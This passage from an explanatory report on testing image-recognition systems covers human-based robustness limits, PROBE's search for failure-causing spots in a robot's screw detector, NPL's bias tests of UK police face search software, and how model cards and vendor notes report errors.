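|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(The paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 for brightness.)

As image contrast changed, people's answers began to change long before their accuracy fell. This can happen when about as many wrong answers become right as right answers become wrong.

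ImageNet-C covers a narrower range of Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost than people could tolerate, and a wider range of brightness. So a classifier could do well on ImageNet-C's noise images and still fail on noise that doesn't affect people's accuracy.

The limits apply only to one task and one kind of image. When Hu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with the tiny images in the CIFAR-10 dataset, the accuracy limit for JPEG compression fell from 0.94 to 0.60. A limit for spotting cars would also be a poor guide to how much blur people can tolerate when telling a 30 sign from an 80 sign.

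### The two requirements and the 13 models

Hu and colleagues turn the limits into two requirements. Let m₀ be a system's accuracy on the original images and m(t) its accuracy on altered images with Δv no greater than t. Let s(t) be the share of those altered images that keep the label the system gave the original. With t_c and t_p for the accuracy and consistency limits in the table, the requirements are

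- correctness-preservation: m(t_c) ≥ m₀;
- prediction-preservation: s(t_p) ≥ s(ε), where ε is a very small visual change.

Prediction-preservation needs no correct labels, so it is a metamorphic test.

The researchers checked 13 image classifiers on the car task, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Their accuracy fell short by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points on ImageNet photographs and by 0.8 to 8.0 points on CIFAR-10.

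The ImageNet failures are weak evidence that the models see worse than people. ResNet50, for example, scored 99.53% on original photographs and 99.08% on noisy ones. To pass, a model's shortfall plus 1.645 standard deviations must be zero or less. For ResNet50, this gives

0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 ≈ 1.45 points,

so it failed. With that standard deviation, it would have needed to score about 1.0 point higher on noisy photographs than on clean ones. Its clean accuracy left room for an improvement of only 0.47 points.

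People were held to a looser standard of proof than the model. The human-tolerated range ends only where the drop in human accuracy is statistically significant, so a drop too small to detect counts as no drop. If people are right 90% of the time on the originals and an interval of Δv contains 250 answers, a measured fall of less than about 3 points would not be significant. In a smaller experiment, even larger drops would go undetected, which would widen the range and make the requirement harder for the model to meet. A fairer rule would allow people and models the same small loss, such as one percentage point.

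Each model also has to match its own performance, which can penalise a good model. In the test with Gaussian noise, resnext101_a+d kept 99.7% of its labels, more than the other five models, but ranked fifth for prediction-preservation because its target was 99.8%. A program that answered "not a car" to every image would satisfy both definitions, since its accuracy and answers would never change. A developer therefore also needs to set a minimum accuracy.

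### Whether human sight is the right standard

People and models can have the same accuracy but fail on different images. Suppose people and a model each recognise 95 of 100 cars in frosty photographs. If the model misses the same five cars as people, its limits are roughly human, but if it misses five others, it overlooks cars that almost anyone would see. Hu and colleagues show several pictures in which people easily recognise a car and ResNet50 does not.

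The requirements compare averages, so they can't distinguish these two cases. A developer could run a more direct test by taking the altered photographs that at least four of five people judged correctly and counting how many the model gets wrong. This would come closer to the principle in the paper's title.

Hu and colleagues answer the objection that the human standard is too hard for machines by suggesting that training on the full range of changes might enable models to meet it, but they left this for future work. For some uses, the standard is too easy. Drivers most need help in darkness or fog too thick to see through, but the requirement doesn't apply there because people fail too. The 0.2-second limit lowers the standard further, since drivers can often look at a sign for longer.

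A human standard works best as a minimum. It lets developers justify the test range without relying on how well their own model performs, and it makes failures on objects that people easily recognise hard to excuse. But some tasks require more information than a person's yes-or-no answer provides. For example, a robot that removes screws has to know precisely where each screw is.

### PROBE: searching for small changes that cause failures

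The Danish Technological Institute is developing a robot that replaces laptop screens. A camera photographs the laptop, and an object detector finds the screws that the robot must remove. A detection error can leave the job unfinished or damage the laptop. The institute already trained its detectors on flipped, blurred and brightened images, but had no systematic way to test the detectors.

*Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROBE, a program that searches for soft-edged coloured spots that mislead the detector when added to a photograph. Seven numbers define each spot: two for its position, one each for its radius and the softness of its edge, and three for its colour. The spot must be on or close to a labelled object, and it can change each colour value by at most 48 on a scale of 0 to 255.

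PROBE tries to make three quantities as small as possible:

- f₁, the detector's average confidence in its detections with the correct label;
- f₂, the average overlap between those detections and the labelled boxes;
- f₃, the share of the picture that the spot changes, multiplied by the strength of the change as a fraction of the maximum allowed.

A stronger spot usually does more damage, so no single spot is best on all three measures. PROBE starts with 40 random spots and improves them over 500 generations by combining and altering the better ones. It favours a spot if no other is at least as good on all three measures and better on one. Each run tests 20,000 spots and keeps up to 40, so ten runs produce up to 400 for each photograph.

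The search can produce four types of failure:

- a missed detection, when the detector does not find an object that is there;
- a misclassification, when it gives an object the wrong label;
- a mislocalisation, when the label is right but the box is badly placed;
- an ambiguous detection, when it makes conflicting predictions for the same object.

Isaku and colleagues tested three detectors, each on photographs from its own training set, and compared PROBE with a program that tried the same number of spots at random.

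| Detector's training images | Photographs | Failure rate, PROBE | Failure rate, random | Most common failure with PROBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 331 | 26.3% | 9.9% | Misclassification |
| Screws and other objects | 400 | 23.3% | 6.4% | Misclassification |
| Extended with screw fixtures | 71 | 10.4% | 1.5% | Mislocalisation |

PROBE also caused failures with weaker or smaller spots. For the detector trained on fixtures, PROBE's failing spots averaged 0.0039 on f₃, compared with 0.0152 for the random ones.

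### Why 26.3% is not a failure rate in use

These percentages describe spots that a program chose. The robot's failure rate in use also depends on how often each condition occurs in the workshop. If harmful reflections appear in 2% of workshop photographs and cause an error in a quarter of those, they cause failures in 0.5% of all workshop photographs, regardless of the failure rate found in a search.

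PROBE searches for spots that cause failures, which raises its failure rate. It also keeps some faint, harmless spots because they score well on f₃, which lowers the rate. The 26.3% is therefore neither an average over realistic conditions nor a worst case. The random search doesn't give a realistic average either, since it places every spot near a labelled object and picks colours and sizes without regard to how often they occur in a workshop.

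Testing on training photographs could also make the detectors look more robust than they are. On 25 photographs that none of them had been trained on, PROBE's failure rates were 42.9%, 37.3% and 15.2%. That is too few photographs to establish a rate, but all three results were higher than on the training images.

Failure rates found by searching are more useful for comparing detectors on the same photographs. They also show that reusing old tests can understate how often a detector fails. On the 25 photographs, spots that PROBE had found using the other two detectors made the fixture-trained detector fail only 0.8% and 2.4% of the time. A fresh search against that detector raised the rate to 15.2%. Isaku and colleagues recommend starting with old failures when testing a new version, but warn that passing them does not guarantee robustness.

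They also suggest adding the failures to the training data, but have not tested this. AI Singapore's *Robustness Testing of AI Systems* gives an example from a model that classifies people's activities from their body positions. The search tool DeepHunter mirrored the positions and prioritised inputs that produced new patterns of activity inside the model. It found 2,193 errors in 5,000 rounds. After the developers retrained the model on additional altered data, the same search found 94 errors, while accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 65.3% to 64.3%. AI Singapore concludes that the new model will probably cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but the test supports this only for mirrored positions.

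### Taking the pass mark from the task

A detection can get worse without counting as a failure. For the detector trained on black screws, 10.5% of the spots that caused no failure still changed the box overlap by more than 0.05. The share was 17.5% for the detector trained on screws and other objects, and 0.02% for the one trained on fixtures. Isaku and colleagues treat changes of this size as violations, but say that experts on the task should set the limit.

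The robot's tools offer a way to do that. If a square box is the right size but has moved sideways by a fraction d of its width, its overlap with the correct box is

overlap = (1 − d) / (1 + d).

In one of the paper's examples, a spot reduces the overlap from 0.92 to 0.78, and the detection still counts as correct. If the error is entirely sideways and the screw head is 5 mm wide, the box's error grows from about 0.2 mm to 0.6 mm. Testers commonly accept an overlap of 0.5, which would allow an error of 1.7 mm. If the screwdriver can tolerate only 0.5 mm, a tenth of the screw head's width, the overlap must be at least 0.82, and the box with an overlap of 0.78 would fail.

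The developer still has to decide how often the robot may miss. If 300 fresh workshop photographs all had an overlap of at least 0.82, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. A PROBE run of 20,000 spots without a failure would give no such bound, because each generation of spots builds on the one before and the spots are not a random sample of what the robot's camera will see.

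## Police face search in the UK: tests by an independent laboratory

Police who use face search software have to choose a threshold, which is how similar two faces must be before the software reports a match. In 2024, an independent laboratory found that the software used by UK police made far more false matches for some groups than for others. Police chiefs raised the threshold, but lowered it again after the number of results fell by three quarters.

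The software searches the Police National Database (PND), which combines records from forces across the UK. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, typically from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media. The software compares it with about 19 million photographs that police took of people in custody. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's findings, forces make around 25,000 of these searches a month.

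### How the threshold trades one error for another

The software scores each stored photograph for similarity to the submitted picture. It returns the highest-scoring candidates, but leaves out any below a set score called the match threshold. Without a threshold, every search returns a list, even when the person in the picture has never been in custody and every candidate is therefore someone else.

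Two error rates describe the results:

- The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the database that fail to return them.
- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return someone anyway.

Suppose an officer makes ten searches. Five are for people in the database, whose stored photographs score 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.78. The other five are for people who are not in it, and the most similar photographs of strangers score 0.86, 0.79, 0.74, 0.68 and 0.62.

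| Threshold | Right person missed | False negative rate | Stranger returned | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.70 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 3 of 5 | 60% |

Now suppose the software scores strangers 0.03 higher when they are women. At a threshold of 0.90, women still get no false matches. At 0.80, their false positive rate is 40% instead of 20%. The same software can therefore look fair at one threshold and biased at another.

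### The test of the software in use

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, tested the version of Cognitec's software that the Police National Database uses and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It reused photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras plus some police cadets, from an earlier test for London's Metropolitan Police. The volunteers had stated their own ethnicity and gender, so NPL did not have to guess them from the pictures, as testers of captioning systems often do.

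1. NPL built a gallery of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each combination of gender and three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white).
2. It added one custody-style photograph of each volunteer and searched with the other 3,513 pictures of them. These included selfies and pictures taken with phones and digital cameras. Each search should have returned the volunteer.
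3. It then searched with all 3,914 pictures, each time leaving the volunteer's own photograph out of the gallery. Each search should have returned nobody.

With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The next table shows what happened when NPL applied one.

| Threshold | False negative rate, all | False positive rate, all | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
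| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

NPL examined missed matches at 0.90, where there were no false ones, and false matches at 0.80.

| Group | False negative rate at 0.90 | False positive rate at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
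| Women | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Men | 9.2% | 1.5% |
| Asian women | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 17.0% | 0.4% |
| White women | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| White men | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Aged 12–20 | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Aged 21–29 | 7.9% | 5.2% |
| Aged 30–41 | 6.1% | 2.2% |
| Aged 42–76 | 8.6% | 0.1% |

The 5.5% figure for Black people combines very different rates for women and men. At a threshold of 0.80, the software returned a stranger in about one in ten searches for Black women, but one in 250 for Black men. At 0.90, Black men had the highest rate of missed matches, although the difference from Black women was just short of statistically significant in NPL's test.

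The false match rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women, but this ratio is very uncertain. The white women's rate is 0.1% with a standard error of 0.1%, which is what a single volunteer with a false match would produce. The rate for Black women is still clearly higher, because its standard error of 2.6 points gives a plausible range of about 5% to 15%.

A false match harms the person the software returns, not the unknown person in the picture, though the two are usually of the same ethnicity and gender. NPL therefore estimated who would appear first in false results at a threshold of 0.70 if the people in the pictures had the same mix of ethnicity and gender as the people police arrest. Asian men are about 7% of those arrested but would make up 27% of the false matches. Black women are 1% of those arrested but would make up 9% of the false matches, while white men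 are 69% of those arrested and would make up 29%.

### What the test left out

The volunteers' pictures were much clearer than most CCTV. Every face was complete and in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the photographers retook blurred phone pictures. Lighting and backgrounds varied, and sunglasses and sunhats were allowed, but the test included no stills from dashcams or doorbell cameras. Results on clear photographs are a poor guide to results on bad ones, as they are for product captions for blind users. NPL warned that image quality changes the scores, so a threshold may need adjusting for each use.

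The difference was large for another system, Corsight's live face recognition, which scans passers-by. NPL found that it recognised 89% of people on a watchlist. When Essex Police tried it with paid actors, it recognised only 50.7% at the force's usual threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Live cameras also miss people who turn away, so the gap may be smaller for still pictures.

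The Police National Database (PND) is about 100 times the size of NPL's gallery, and a larger gallery contains more lookalikes. In NPL's figures for Corsight, a watchlist ten times as long produced ten times as many false matches. If the mix of people in the PND resembles that of recent arrests, it has about 190,000 photographs of Black women, six times as many as the test, and 13 million of white men, more than 400 times as many. False positive rates at a given threshold would then be higher for everyone than in the test, and the gap between searches for Black women and searches for white men could be smaller. But a particular Black woman in the database would still be more likely to be wrongly matched to another Black woman than a particular white man would be to another white man.

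NPL did not test whether officers notice false matches, although the Home Office defends the system mainly by pointing to human review. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews the match, and police are supposed to find other evidence before they act.

### What police and officials did with the results

Officials had evidence of uneven performance before NPL's test. In 2022, Home Office tests of the upgraded software found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Their investigation drew partly on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates forces.

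The Home Office commissioned NPL's test in winter 2023, and police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The NPCC then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the differences between groups. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the NPCC reversed the change the following month. (In Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a later inspection, both the announcement and the reversal fall in November 2024.)

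At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have removed about 10,500 results. The loss to police depends on how many of those were correct. On NPL's clear pictures, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removes only about 8% of the true matches. If the same were true of police pictures, nearly all the missing results would have been false. But true matches also score lower in blurred pictures, so the higher threshold may have removed many useful leads. Police could check this by running both thresholds on pictures from cases they had solved without face search.

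The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. But the Home Office says the "operational setting" finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. If that figure comes from NPL's table, the threshold is about 0.80 or lower. At such thresholds, the false positive rate in the test was at least 2.7% overall and at least 9.9% for Black women. The Home Office described the problem as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances", which is hard to reconcile with a difference between groups at the everyday setting.

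The public learned of the results on 4 December 2025, about 15 months after police chiefs did. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had known for about a week. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing that we had not previously been told about this". The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, concluded that police had used the technology "without adequate safeguards in place". According to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, the commissioners knew of no one who had been harmed, but said this was "more by luck than design".

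Responding to the reversal, Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, asked in comments to Wilding and Boffey whether the technology helps police only when they "accept racial and gender biases". A Home Office spokesperson replied that there was "human involvement in every step of the process" and that a replacement was on its way.

### Testing the replacement before use

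The Home Office chose an algorithm from the company Idemia through a competitive procurement, based partly on how bidders' algorithms performed in its own tests. Its *Summary* (2025) of this work gives no scores or pass marks. For its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory ran Idemia's algorithm on the same volunteers' pictures that it used for Cognitec's.

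Idemia's scores run into the thousands, so its thresholds are not comparable with Cognitec's. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a stranger was 3,051. Any threshold between them gave no missed matches and no false matches, so error rates did not differ between groups.

At lower thresholds, false positive rates still differed less between groups than with Cognitec. When the overall rate was 2.0%, it was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women, but NPL found no statistically significant differences. When the overall rate was 5%, people under 42 had significantly more false matches than older people. At a very high threshold, the algorithm missed significantly more women than men, and more Black women than Black men.

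NPL's results are strong evidence that Idemia's algorithm is better than the old one on clear photographs, but weaker evidence that the new service will make no errors. With no false matches in 3,914 searches, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.08% on the false match rate. However, the searches came from only 401 people, 60 of them Black women, and pictures of the same person are not independent tests. Counting each person once, the bound is about 0.7% overall and 5% for Black women. NPL also identified the error-free range from the scores in these tests, so confirming it would require new pictures.

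The larger database also affects the choice of threshold. One search in 3,914 returned a stranger with a score of 3,051. If lookalikes increase in proportion to the number of photographs, a score that high would occur in about one in 37 searches of a database of 19 million. This estimate depends on a single score, but it shows why a threshold of 3,052 might not be high enough. The Home Office plans to use NPL's results and other evidence to choose the threshold, and then to monitor the service in use.

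### How NIST's evaluation differs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing evaluation of face recognition algorithms from many vendors. Its leaderboard compares the algorithms' false negative rates (how often they miss the right person) at the same false positive rate. *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*, a February 2026 article in The Conversation, reports that the top 16 algorithms all had false negative rates below 1% with false positives held at 0.3%.

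Holding one error rate constant makes the comparison fair, because a vendor cannot improve its ranking by choosing a convenient threshold. But the comparison does not show how a system performs at the threshold a police force chooses. If the PND's threshold is 0.80 or lower, its false positive rate in NPL's test was at least nine times NIST's 0.3%, although the two tests used different pictures. NPL's results for Cognitec also contradict the same article's suggestion that lower accuracy on non-white faces is no longer a problem with the systems in use in the UK.

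A good ranking also applies only to the version that NIST tested. Cognitec released the PND's version in 2020 and has since updated it several times, and NIST recorded improvements, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The PND was still using the 2020 version when the results came out.

The two kinds of test work well in sequence. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) explains that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police knew from NIST that their supplier, NEC, had a strong algorithm, and then asked NPL to test it for their own uses. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that NPL again found more false matches for Black people at lower thresholds.

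Test results for one algorithm can't justify the threshold for another. Essex Police said it would set its Corsight system "at 0.6 or above" to treat groups equally, but that number came from NPL's test of NEC's algorithm. Essex later paused its live system after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

### What inspectors found in 2026

In November 2026, the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a face search match. This weakens the argument that officers will catch the software's mistakes. Biometric Update reports that about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about whether a match counts as legal evidence of identity (it does not). In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, nearly two-thirds could not recall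 any face recognition training in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users took part, so the share among all users could be quite different.

Forces also kept too few records to show how well the checks worked. They are supposed to audit 1% of their searches. According to NPCC figures in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, two forces had audited that share and ten had audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who could not access the database, and 22 sent in incomplete information or none.

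Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, at home in Southampton after Thames Valley Police's software falsely matched him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he said he had never visited. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) describes the case, and the campaign group Big Brother Watch says police held him for nine hours. One case cannot show that bias in the Police National Database (PND) algorithm causes wrongful arrests. National Police Chiefs' Council documents from November 2025 recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from PND searches, and the inspectors could not establish whether bias had contributed to any. Because there have been so few audits, the lack of reports is weak evidence that no wrongful arrests occurred.

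HMICFRS found that face search can be valuable and proportionate when police use it properly, and made 16 recommendations on training, records and oversight. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called it "alarming" that officers treated a probability score as evidence, and objected to the continued use of "biased settings".

The government now plans a law on police face recognition and a regulator with the power to pause its use. Forces would have to provide evidence from independent tests that their systems do not discriminate by age, gender or race, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. That evidence would be useful only if the tests used the same software version and threshold as the force, and pictures like those its officers submit. The Home Office had planned to test Idemia's algorithm operationally in early 2026,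 and now expects to make it available to forces in 2027.

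## Writing up failures: model cards, checklists and vendor notes

Like police forces, other buyers need to know which software version, threshold and kind of picture a test result applies to. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a standard way to report this in a model card, a document of one or two pages that a developer publishes with a trained model. The researchers, most of them at Google, compared model cards to the datasheets that show how an electronic component performs under different test conditions. At the time, machine learning had no standard stress tests or format for reporting results, and systematic errors often came to light only when the people they had harmed complained.

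### What goes on a model card

The table lists the nine sections, with an invented example for the fire-extinguisher checker described earlier.

| Section | What the developer reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version and changes since the last version | Version 2, which replaces version 1 |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses that are out of scope | Routine building inspections; not for checking that an extinguisher works |
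| Factors | Conditions that may affect performance, and which of them the developer tested | Light, distance and type of phone; tested for light and distance |
| Metrics | Error measures, decision threshold and uncertainty | False "yes" and false "no" rates, with margins of error |
| Evaluation data | Test images, why the developer chose them and how they were prepared | 2,000 photographs from real inspections |
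| Training data | The same details, where possible | Web photographs, mostly of offices |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations | Error rates in dim light, at a distance, and both together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them | A false "yes" leaves a corridor without an extinguisher |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the tests and advice to users | No test on extinguishers inside cabinets |

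The factors section covers groups of people, cameras and surroundings. Developers list every condition they expect to matter and, separately, the ones they tested, and explain any difference. A reader can then tell an untested condition from one that was tested and caused no problems. Developers must also report results for combinations of factors. In the test of police face search, for example, the overall false match rate for Black people hid a large gap between women and men.

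Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to list, under out-of-scope uses, the mistakes a reasonable buyer might make, such as confusing the model with a similar one or trying it on a related task. They took the idea from warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples restricts a model to black-and-white images and directs users with colour images to another model. This is more useful than a general warning that the model "may make errors", because the buyer learns what to do instead.

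### The smile detector

To demonstrate the format, Mitchell and colleagues wrote a card for a model that detects whether a person in a photograph is smiling. The model's intended uses include adding cartoon smiles to pictures, finding cheerful photographs and describing people to blind users. The card rules out detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the training photographs judged whether a face was smiling, not how the person felt.

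The card reports four error rates:

- the false positive rate, the share of unsmiling people whom the model labels as smiling;
- the false negative rate, the share of smiling people whom it labels as not smiling;
- the false discovery rate, the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong;
- the false omission rate, the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

At the chosen threshold, all four error rates were between 4% and 14%. Charts show each rate by age and gender, with 95% confidence intervals. Older men had a much higher false discovery rate than other groups, and men overall had a higher false negative rate than women. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the model may be a poor choice for a diverse group of users, and suggest training it further on images of older men.

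The result for older men needs careful interpretation, because a false discovery rate depends on what share of a group is smiling. Suppose the model wrongly labels 5% of unsmiling people and misses 10% of smiling people, whatever their age. In a group of 1,000 people with 500 smiling, the model gives 450 correct "smiling" labels and 25 false ones, so its false discovery rate is about 5%. If only 200 of the 1,000 are smiling, it gives 180 correct labels and 40 false ones, and the rate rises to 18%. Older men may therefore have a high rate partly because they smile less in the test photographs, which are all of celebrities. A developer can check this by comparing false positive rates between groups, since those don't depend on how many people smile.

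The card also lists eight conditions that may matter (gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity) and discloses that the test covered only gender and age, because no public collection of smiling photographs had labels for the rest. Someone building a tool for blind people could not learn from the card how the system handles dim or blurred photographs.

### Vision Checklist: adding robustness tests

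*Vision Checklist* (Du, Legastelois and colleagues, 2022) presents a set of tests designed to fill that gap for image classifiers. The program divides a photograph into square patches and rotates, covers, blurs or shuffles them. It can also use images altered in other ways.

| Test | What changes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Random patches | Patches chosen at random | The label stays the same |
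| Centre or edge | Only the middle or only the outer part | Changes to the middle do more damage |
| Adversarial | Small changes calculated to mislead the model | The label stays the same |
| Counterfactual | The regions that the model relies on most | The label stays the same if people can still recognise the object |
| Unfamiliar data | The background, or the whole collection of images | The label stays the same |
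| Visual explanation | Nothing, or patches in regions that matter more or less | The highlighted regions make sense to a person |

Each test starts from a written hypothesis. A template might state that after the program rotates p% of the patches, the model will give q% of the images the same label as before. The tester chooses p and q. The report shows the pass rate for each test in a bar chart. Du and colleagues intend these results for the evaluation part of a model card.

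A report should also give the number of images behind a pass rate. If the tester sets q at 90 and the model keeps the label on 352 of 400 images, its pass rate is 88%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The model falls short of q, but the test can't show that its true rate is below 90%.

Du and colleagues compared a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, with ResNet50, which slides small filters across it. They found that

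- covering patches did much more damage than rotating or blurring them;
- changes to the centre did more damage than changes elsewhere;
- ViT withstood changes to patches better than ResNet50, and also did better on ImageNet-C and two other collections of difficult images;
- both models had high average accuracy on Waterbirds but much lower accuracy on their worst slice;
- on medical images, both were very sensitive to a covered centre.

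The patch tests may favour ViT. ViT already divides images into patches, so rotating a patch may disturb ViT less than it disturbs a filter that crosses the patch's edges. The results on the other collections are better evidence that ViT is more robust, since those images do not depend on a patch grid.

The medical result is harder to interpret. If the program covers the only sign of disease, a model that reports no disease is correct about the remaining image but still fails the test. A doctor would probably fail it too. The tester would need to have people label a sample of the covered images before counting such answers as errors.

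The same problem affects rotated patches. Du and colleagues usually treat an unchanged label as a pass because they assume the object is still recognisable. But they also describe patch rotation as a way to test whether a model relies on superficial features once the picture's meaning has been destroyed, and in that case an unchanged label would be a bad sign. Readers therefore can't interpret a bar chart labelled "rotation, 80%" unless the report states which hypothesis was being tested.

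They also recommend drawing test images from the whole dataset, including the training images, because a small test set reveals only a fraction of the errors. This is a reasonable way to look for failures, but a card should report results on training images separately, since those results may be too favourable.

### Two vendors' documents

Vendors of vision services publish their own versions of model cards. Microsoft's *Image Analysis transparency note* covers a service that tags images, writes captions, detects objects and reads text. Amazon Web Services' AI Service Card, *Rekognition face matching*, covers software that scores the similarity of two faces. The card describes the release current on 30 October 2024.

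| | Microsoft, Image Analysis | AWS, Rekognition face matching |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable uses | Identifying faces, classifying age or gender, medical diagnosis | Cartoon and non-human faces; police use in criminal investigations, under a moratorium |
| Difficult conditions | Regional landmarks and brands; for image search, recent events and abstract terms; for video, actions such as falling | Lighting, head pose, focus, resolution, covered faces, expression, altered skin tone |
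| Error rates | None in the section on accuracy | Worst results among six groups, on clear images |
| Advice to customers | Test on your own labelled images and adjust the threshold | The same, and retest periodically |

Microsoft clearly describes one failure mode of its image search. The search always returns something, so a user who looks for "dogs playing in the backyard" in a collection that contains only pictures of people will get pictures of people. The description gives both the condition and the consequence, and it needs no error rate because the failure happens whenever nothing in the collection matches the search.

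For tags and captions, a buyer also needs to know how often errors occur. Microsoft's section on accuracy explains precision and recall but gives no figure for either, and its definition of recall is misleading. Recall is normally the share of the objects in a picture that the system correctly finds. Microsoft describes it as how many objects the system detects "without regard to their correctness", a definition under which a tagger could raise its recall by reporting objects that aren't in the picture.

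Microsoft's advice on gender also seems inconsistent. It tells customers not to use the service to classify gender, but lets developers of tools for blind people choose captions such as "a man and a woman sitting on a bench". Microsoft's *Overview* of how to generate image descriptions warns that captions may "on rare occasions" call a man a "woman" or a woman a "girl". It recommends a newer version that offers gender-neutral captions. For the older version, it suggests discarding captions with a confidence below 0.4. Neither "rare" nor 0.4 is an error rate, so someone would have to check a few hundred captions above the threshold to estimate one.

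AWS publishes error rates for Rekognition. An independent laboratory, iBeta, tested it at a similarity threshold of 95 out of 100, with people divided into six groups by skin tone and gender. In the group with the worst result on each measure, Rekognition recognised 99.97185% of pairs that showed the same person (about one missed match in 3,550) and rejected 99.99988% of pairs that showed different people (about one false match in 830,000).

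Even this low false match rate can produce errors, because a search compares one face with a whole collection. AWS expects some customers to have collections of millions. If the rate applied to every comparison, a search of one million strangers would produce 1.2 false matches on average, and about 70% of searches would return at least one. The true figures could be lower, because this is the worst group's rate and a collection contains people from every group, or higher, because iBeta used only sharp, well-lit photographs with nothing in front of the face.

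AWS names seven conditions that make matching harder but gives no error rate for any of them. It says a blurry doorway camera will probably produce different error rates from a good phone camera, but not how different. It also suggests that customers searching films or photo albums could lower the threshold to 80, but gives no error rates at that setting.

The card also omits the size of iBeta's test. A test of only 2,000 people could support a result reported to five decimal places, because they form about two million pairs of different people. But each person would appear in 1,999 of those pairs, so the pairs would not be independent, and one person whose face resembles many others could account for many of the errors.

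AWS excludes images "too blurry and grainy for the face to be recognized by a human". According to Biometric Update's *Amazon rolling out AI Service Cards for transparency on facial recognition limitations*, it had the same exclusion when it launched the cards in 2022. This standard is based on human recognition, like the one Hu and colleagues tested for cars, but it has no measured limit. If one of a customer's employees can recognise the face in an image and another can't, the customer can't tell whether the service supports that image.

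AWS's card *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness* covers software that checks whether a real person is in front of the camera. It adds conditions specific to that task, such as screen brightness, screen size and camera frame rate. The list helps developers choose which phones to test, but it doesn't replace testing them.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4V had the opposite weakness to the Rekognition card. It described specific errors, such as merging neighbouring labels in a diagram, but gave no rate for most of them. A buyer needs each entry to include both a description of the error and its rate.

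### A failure entry for false cats

The Pandora study contains enough information to draft a failure write-up. Its captioner's word detector often detected cats in images that had none. The table shows what a developer could write about this error and marks what the study doesn't establish.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | The word detector reports a cat in photographs without one |
| System | The captioner that Fang and colleagues described in 2015 |
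| Version | **Not reported** |
| Date of test | **Not reported**; no later than November 2016 |
| Sample | 1,000 random photographs from COCO's validation set |
| Condition | **Not reported**: what the photographs with false cats have in common |
| Observed rate | About 200 photographs with a reported cat and 38 with a real one, so at least 81% of the reports were false |
| Consequence | Captions were less often satisfactory in a cluster that included many reported cats; the number that wrongly mention a cat is **not reported** |
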